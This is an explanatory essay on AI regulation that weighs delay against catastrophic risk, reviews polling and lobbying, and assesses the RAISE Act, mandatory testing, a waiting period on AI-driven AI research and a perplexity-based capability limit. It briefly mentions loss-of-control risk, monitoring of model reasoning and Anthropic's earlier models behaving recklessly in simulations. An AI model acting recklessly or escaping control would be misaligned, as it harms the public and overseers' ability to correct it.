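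Contractualism doesn't always favour regulation. Suppose the early model would also give 1,000 people with a fatal disease a 30 per cent better chance of survival. Each of them would have a stronger claim than a hospital patient facing a 10 per cent risk, so a contractualist might have to allow the release if there were no way to protect both groups.

Rethink Priorities argues that contractualism gives little support to preventing human extinction, because a typical donation to that cause reduces each person's risk very little. A law could do much more than a donation. If it cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 7, every living person's chance of survival would rise by 3 percentage points, which would give each of them a strong claim. If it cut the chance by a thousandth of a percentage point, the dying patients' claims would clearly be stronger.

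Future people count for very little on this view, because any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist. If we add up lives instead, future people can outweigh everyone alive now. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, but 10 billion if we include the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future. He now considers such figures an impractical detour, since the danger to living people is reason enough to act.

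### When delay costs lives

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who proposes to slow AI has to be able to answer people who have lost someone this way. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he still wants a slower pace.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent. The threshold is so high because the model assumes that people could live for more than a thousand years if superintelligence does not kill them.

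Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The simple model ignores, for example, how the benefits are distributed. His later models account for more and still often favour accepting a high risk, and giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving even faster. But he warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis omits important considerations. A life-years total leaves out much that people care about, such as whether their children survive.

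The 97 per cent figure also comes from comparing launching superintelligence with never having it, whereas most proposed rules would only delay AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence immediately ended all deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough.

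The argument that delay kills people is correct, but whether a delay is justified depends on what developers do with the extra time. Amodei thinks that a year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If officials merely left applications unread for a year, people would die without making AI any safer. The effect on medicine may also be smaller than the calculation implies, since new drugs would still need clinical trials, and a disclosure law would hardly delay anything.

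The surgery comparison is also weak because a surgeon operates on one patient, who has agreed to it, while superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at once. An 80-year-old with cancer might sensibly accept a 10 per cent risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, but they can't choose separately. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he is not merely defending the interests of the young.

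### What the public wants

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in February and March 2026, 65 per cent of adults thought the government had done "too little" to regulate it, 26 per cent "about the right amount" and 8 per cent "too much". Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, reports in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that in October 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less.

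These questions mention no trade-off, so it is easy to answer "more". A 2025 Gallup survey did include one, asking people to choose between keeping safety and data security rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and developing AI as quickly as possible, "even if it means reducing rules". Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. But the question didn't specify the rules or how much they would slow development.

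Fear of China doesn't seem to reverse the result. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. But in the Gallup survey, 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

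The alternative on offer can change the answer a great deal. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies:

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | A ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
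| A ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Most voters preferred standards when they could choose them, but a campaigner could still truthfully quote the third row as a majority for a ban. The institute favours stronger oversight and used an opt-in online panel, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Its wording probably also raised support for standards, because it mentioned preventing bioweapons, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity. But at least 59 per cent supported oversight in each of the eight ways the institute asked about it.

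Australians' answers also depended on the options offered. They most often preferred a balance between safety and innovation, but without that option, 69 per cent chose strict rules over minimal ones, according to Minderoo's campaign research in *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026).

In a September poll, 64 per cent of American adults said AI is developing too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

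People can want AI rules without trusting the government to make them. In a February 2026 survey covered by Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and 59 per cent had little or none in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly", according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts, 33 per cent a new federal agency and 21 per cent AI companies. These answers fit a law that requires independent testing better than one that relies on officials or companies alone.

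The polls don't prove that any rule is right. A majority can impose an unfair burden on a minority, including patients who need a treatment soon. AI is also not most voters' main concern. In October, 61 per cent put inflation and the cost of living among their top five issues, while 21 per cent chose AI, up from 7 per cent in December 2025.

### Spending on lobbying and elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

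These totals include lobbying about chips, data centres and government contracts, so they don't show how much each side spent on safety rules. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic, which supports binding rules, spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

Election spending is easier to divide into sides. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

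The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. It raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million.

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and had spent $20.8 million by July, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a linked non-profit, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic has barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. Such a restriction can still free a group's other money for campaigning.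 Each network also has an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors, so the public record is incomplete.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence about whether voters wanted regulation.

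In the Bores race, the side that favours regulation spent nearly twice as much as the side that opposes it, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But the largest known donors to the networks on both sides are AI companies or people who made money from AI. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Future victims of an AI accident are even harder to organise, because they don't yet know who they are.

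## The objections applied to three kinds of rule

New York's RAISE Act, Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing and the recent proposals to limit the pace of AI development are progressively stricter, and an objection that defeats one may fail against another. For the first two, suppose covered developers have a 1 to 10 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm, h, is then between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. These figures are invented, but they help show which assumption decides the result.

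### A disclosure law: the RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) describes its two main duties. Developers had to publish a safety and security protocol for their most powerful models and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a mass-casualty or billion-dollar disaster. The attorney general could sue for penalties of $10 million to $30 million. The second duty made the bill stricter than a pure disclosure rule, because a company could publish its protocol and still break the law if its safeguards were inadequate.

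Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, opposed the bill in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, replied there and summarised Frazier's four objections:

- The penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones.
- The attorney general has limited resources and would allocate them badly.
- Terms such as "appropriate", "unreasonable" and "safety protocol" are ambiguous.
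- There may not be enough independent auditors to check compliance.

The arithmetic supports the first objection. A $30 million penalty is 0.06 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 30 per cent of the training budget of a developer that has just crossed the threshold.

Salib says the criticisms are not exactly wrong but could be made of any law. Every statute contains some vague words, every regulator is short of resources, and a given fine hurts a start-up more than a large company. He also thinks the bill handled these problems fairly well, because it spared nearly all start-ups, let companies choose their own precautions, barred private lawsuits and capped the penalties. In his view, critics should reject such a bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to think Congress will offer it.

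This reply is good on vagueness and penalties but weaker on enforcement and auditors, where the size of the problem matters. An office with nobody able to judge a safety protocol will achieve much less than one with 30 engineers, even if both are short of staff. The advice to accept the law on offer could also justify a bad bill, so it depends on Salib's separate argument that this bill was light and well targeted.

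Events have mostly supported his predictions. He expected no federal safety law soon, and nearly 18 months later Congress has not passed one. He also thought states might copy each other's laws instead of passing incompatible ones. New York did this when it replaced the 2025 text, including the clause on unreasonable risk, with an article close to California's disclosure law.

The enacted version resolves some of Frazier's objections and strengthens another. The main duties now apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. That can't ruin any of them, but it is even less likely to worry a large developer. The shortage of auditors no longer matters in New York, which doesn't require an audit, though it could matter in Illinois from 2028. Repealing the clause on unreasonable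 risk removed its ambiguity, but also a way to challenge a company that takes a reckless risk it never promised to avoid.

The most serious general objection to the enacted version is that it is unnecessary. The rule takes effect a year after California's law and covers largely the same companies, so it may change little. The objection was much weaker in June 2025, when neither state had such a law in force.

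The flexibility objection mostly fails against both versions, because companies decide how to make their models safe and can change their methods. The strength of the futility objection depends on the law's purpose. Whatever China does, New York can inform the public about the developers its law covers, but it can't stop someone from misusing a foreign open model. The escalation objection fails because publishing a safety plan doesn't delay a model.

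The cost is also small. If ten developers each spend $10 million a year on compliance staff, c is $100 million. To justify that cost, the law has to prevent 1 per cent of the expected harm if h is $10 billion, or 10 per cent if h is $1 billion. Publicity and the threat of legal action might plausibly prevent 1 per cent, but probably not 10. Someone who puts the yearly chance of the disaster at 1 in 1,000 would need the law to prevent all of the harm, so whether the law is worth its cost depends on how large the danger is. This calculation assumes that there would otherwise be no law. If the baseline is California's law instead, both the benefit and the cost of New York's are much smaller.

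### Outside testing with a power to block release

Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing alongside Amodei's June 2026 essay. Amodei compares it to the regulation of aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. The proposal has five parts:

1. Models above a compute threshold undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
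2. The government can block or deter deployment if it finds an unacceptable risk of one of these kinds.
3. The testers are either a government agency or licensed private organisations, as in a regulatory market.
4. Developers protect their model weights, regularly test their own defences and work with the government against major attackers.
5. They promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

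The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress was weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

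In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He would let federal law override state law on frontier AI only where the federal law already covers the same specific matter, though he is more open to national rules on subjects like deepfakes and child safety.

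Whether a government can block a model depends heavily on the legal standard it must meet. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, so a government lawyer would have struggled to prove that releasing the models involved would cause an imminent catastrophe. Under the June proposal, officials could have treated the same breach as evidence of an unacceptable risk. A lower standard of proof blocks more dangerous models but also delays more safe ones.

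Critics on the two sides therefore want opposite changes. Sacks objects to "an FDA for AI" because every month of America's lead counts. Officials could rarely hold a model back under the October draft, so his objection has little force against it, but the draft would also prevent less harm. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants much stricter rules than Anthropic does. He expects disputes over which models to block because the science of assessing risk is undeveloped, but he still thinks government should have the power to block them, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

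The need for a testing law depends on how often developers would refuse voluntary vetting or release a model despite a bad result. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without such a law, which supports the objection that one is unnecessary, but one company's decision is a poor guide to what its competitors would do.

The flexibility objection succeeds against a fixed compute threshold, which will miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. It is less convincing against the tests if evaluators can update them without new legislation. Koonin's complaint that a model has too many uses to test is also somewhat weaker when the law names four risks. But a test can miss even the risk it was designed to detect, as Anthropic's did before the incidents of 2026.

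A more basic weakness is that the June proposal concentrates on release, so it does little about accidents during tests. Amodei's November principles partly address this by requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. He would also let the government block training and internal use.

The futility objection is strongest when a comparable open model will soon be available, though even a few months' delay can help defenders. The government also has to act before a developer publishes a model's weights.

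Cost and escalation depend mainly on how long officials take. Suppose developers release ten models a year, each with a $1 billion training budget, and testing costs $20 million per model. If delaying one model by a month costs its developer $83 million, as in the earlier example, and costs users the same amount, each extra month adds about $1.7 billion to c across the ten models.

With h at $10 billion, a law that prevents 10 per cent of the harm is worth having if it adds less than about two weeks to each release. If it prevents 30 per cent, the limit is about seven weeks. Both limits count delay beyond the baseline, so a six-week review adds two weeks for a developer that already accepts a month of voluntary vetting.

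The cost to users can reverse the result. If users lose ten times as much as developers, the limits fall to about three and nine days. If h is only $1 billion, the law fails at the lower estimate of its effectiveness even with no delay. But someone who expects a disaster costing trillions of dollars could justify waiting many months.

The calculation so far leaves out f, the harm from developers abroad. Suppose that f is also $10 billion, the law prevents 20 per cent of h and each review adds two weeks. If users lose as much as developers, the law's net benefit is about $1 billion, and a 10 per cent increase in f would cancel it. An opponent who relies on escalation has to explain why a two-week delay would help rivals that much or make them that much more reckless.

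### Slowing AI's use in AI research

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone could oppose all substantive safety rules and still want slower progress to give defenders and public institutions time to react. He identifies three methods of pacing: input limits, which reduce the computing power or other resources used in development; safety gates, which developers must pass before going further; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. He thinks developers could easily game input limits.

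Amodei's speed limit applies to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A developer that produced a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wording doesn't forbid the developer from selling the model in the meantime.

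Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei also explained why waiting alone puts a company at a disadvantage. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that he called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A binding rule would avoid much of this disadvantage by making all of them wait, so the claim that the rule is unnecessary fails unless the others adopt a similar wait on their own.

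The wait would delay AI progress by months. Lifland modelled a 60–90 day wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. In the model, the wait postponed AI that could fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group and estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay can be longer than one wait because the rule applies to each new model in turn. But it remains limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

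The two estimates are not independent, so their similarity is little reassurance. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the forecasting model and showed that its results are sensitive to how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a measured improvement has real value. The model forecasts AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027 if this judgment improves quickly and in February 2029 if it improves slowly. That 20-month difference is almost five times as long as Gould and Bostock's estimated delay.

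The flexibility objection depends on how the law defines "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could release many improvements that are each too small to trigger the wait, which would make the real delay shorter than Lifland's estimate. Officials would also have to distinguish research that makes future models more capable from ordinary engineering or safety work. Evaluators inside the companies could help, but they would need access to records of how staff use each model.

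Some of the strongest criticism comes from people who want AI to slow down. Gould and Bostock point out that four months is much less than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain. Lifland thinks many years are needed to make the risk very small, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

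Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection, that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". If alignment is mainly an unsolved scientific problem, a few extra months of careful work may achieve little. Anthropic's newer models behaved less recklessly in its simulations, which is some evidence for Amodei's view, but progress on one fault doesn't show that developers can control superintelligence.

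Mowshowitz also criticises Amodei's "race to the top". He argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". This is a better argument against relying on Anthropic's example than against the speed limit, because a law could raise standards without any company being in the lead.

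Escalation is a serious possibility here. A 126-day delay would use about three-fifths of a seven-month American lead, though it would use less if Chinese developers depend on copying American models. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions.

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening if an American company builds superintelligence first and a 15 per cent chance if a Chinese company does. Suppose also that, without the wait, the Chinese company has a 10 per cent chance of being first. The overall risk is then 10.5 per cent. If the wait reduces the American risk to 9 per cent, it lowers the overall risk as long as China's chance of being first stays below 25 per cent. That limit rises to about 36 per cent if the American risk falls to 8 per cent, and drops to about 18 per cent if the American risk falls only to 9.5 per cent.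 If Mowshowitz's doubt is justified and the extra time doesn't improve safety, the rule raises the overall risk if it increases China's chance at all.

The wait also means that some patients die whom superintelligence could have saved. If superintelligence would immediately end all deaths, as assumed earlier, a 126-day delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.26 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. Counting these deaths lowers the 25 per cent limit to about 21 per cent. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the required reduction is about 0.026 percentage points.

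### A common limit on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring AI progress by how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct tokens in a text of N tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity is:

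−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. In Leicht's terms, this is a safety gate. Because Pachocki proposes it as an industry standard, it would be a voluntary commitment unless a legislature made it law.

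Unlike a compute threshold, a limit of this kind should still register progress that comes from more efficient training.

However, perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. On his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period, OpenAI's models improved greatly through later training and longer reasoning. A limit based only on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of this progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published comparable data from the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers perplexity useful for research but thinks a complete system would have to mitigate its drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

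Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 characters, and the formula's numerator is 200 for each. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 320, they score 0.80 and 0.625. This is easy to correct, because dividing by the number of characters would give both 0.2. Agreeing on a test text is harder, because developers could train on a public one and OpenAI took its own test text from private code.

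The recent acceleration also makes it hard to set a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Models would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current score after more than two years at the earlier rate, but in less than four months at the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data.

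No one has published an estimate of how long developers would need to reach Pachocki's milestone. The limit would resemble the waiting period if they needed three months, but if they needed ten years it would become an indefinite pause on more capable pretraining, and rivals outside the agreement would have time to overtake them. The same break-even calculation applies, except that China's chance of being first would rise with every month developers stayed at the limit.

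### The rules compared

| Objection | RAISE Act | Testing and blocking | Waiting period | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary | Partly succeeds against the enacted version, given California's law | Depends on how many dangerous models companies would release anyway | Fails unless all leading developers wait voluntarily | Fails unless developers stop at the limit voluntarily |
| Flexibility | Mostly fails | Succeeds against a fixed compute threshold, less so against the tests | Depends on the definition of a significantly better model | Succeeds if perplexity is the only measure |
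| Cost | Fails for large developers unless the danger is very small | Depends on the extra weeks of review | Depends on how soon AI would save lives | Depends on how long the milestone takes |
| Futility | Fails if the aim is to inform the public | Partly succeeds where open models soon catch up | Depends on whether a few months improve safety | Depends on whether foreign developers join or lag far behind |
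| Escalation | Fails | Depends on delay and on how rivals respond | Depends on the American lead | Becomes more serious the longer the limit lasts |

Some disputes about these rules come from comparing them with the wrong baseline. The enacted RAISE Act looks more important if we forget that California's law already exists. A pace limit looks more disruptive if we assume that the government would otherwise do nothing. Leicht expects that policymakers who suddenly become alarmed, and have no better method ready, will shut down a laboratory or ban new models. If he is right, a planned waiting period could cause less delay than a shutdown or ban. Supporters make the same mistake if they credit a testing law with preventing a release that the developer would have cancelled anyway.

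Opponents also use arguments against the strictest rule to reject milder ones. A seven-month lead over China is relevant to a limit that delays research by four months, but is no reason to oppose a duty to publish a safety plan. Supporters, in turn, use support for milder rules to defend the strictest when they cite polls favouring safety standards as evidence for a cap on training. Many of the people polled also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful AI.

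A drafting fault does not justify rejecting every rule of that kind, because it can be corrected. New York changed its penalties and its threshold in a single amendment, and measuring perplexity per character instead of per token would correct for differences in how models split text into tokens. But no redrafting would make a pretraining score measure what a model learns later, which is a reason to reject a limit based on perplexity alone. Legislators could still use a different measure.
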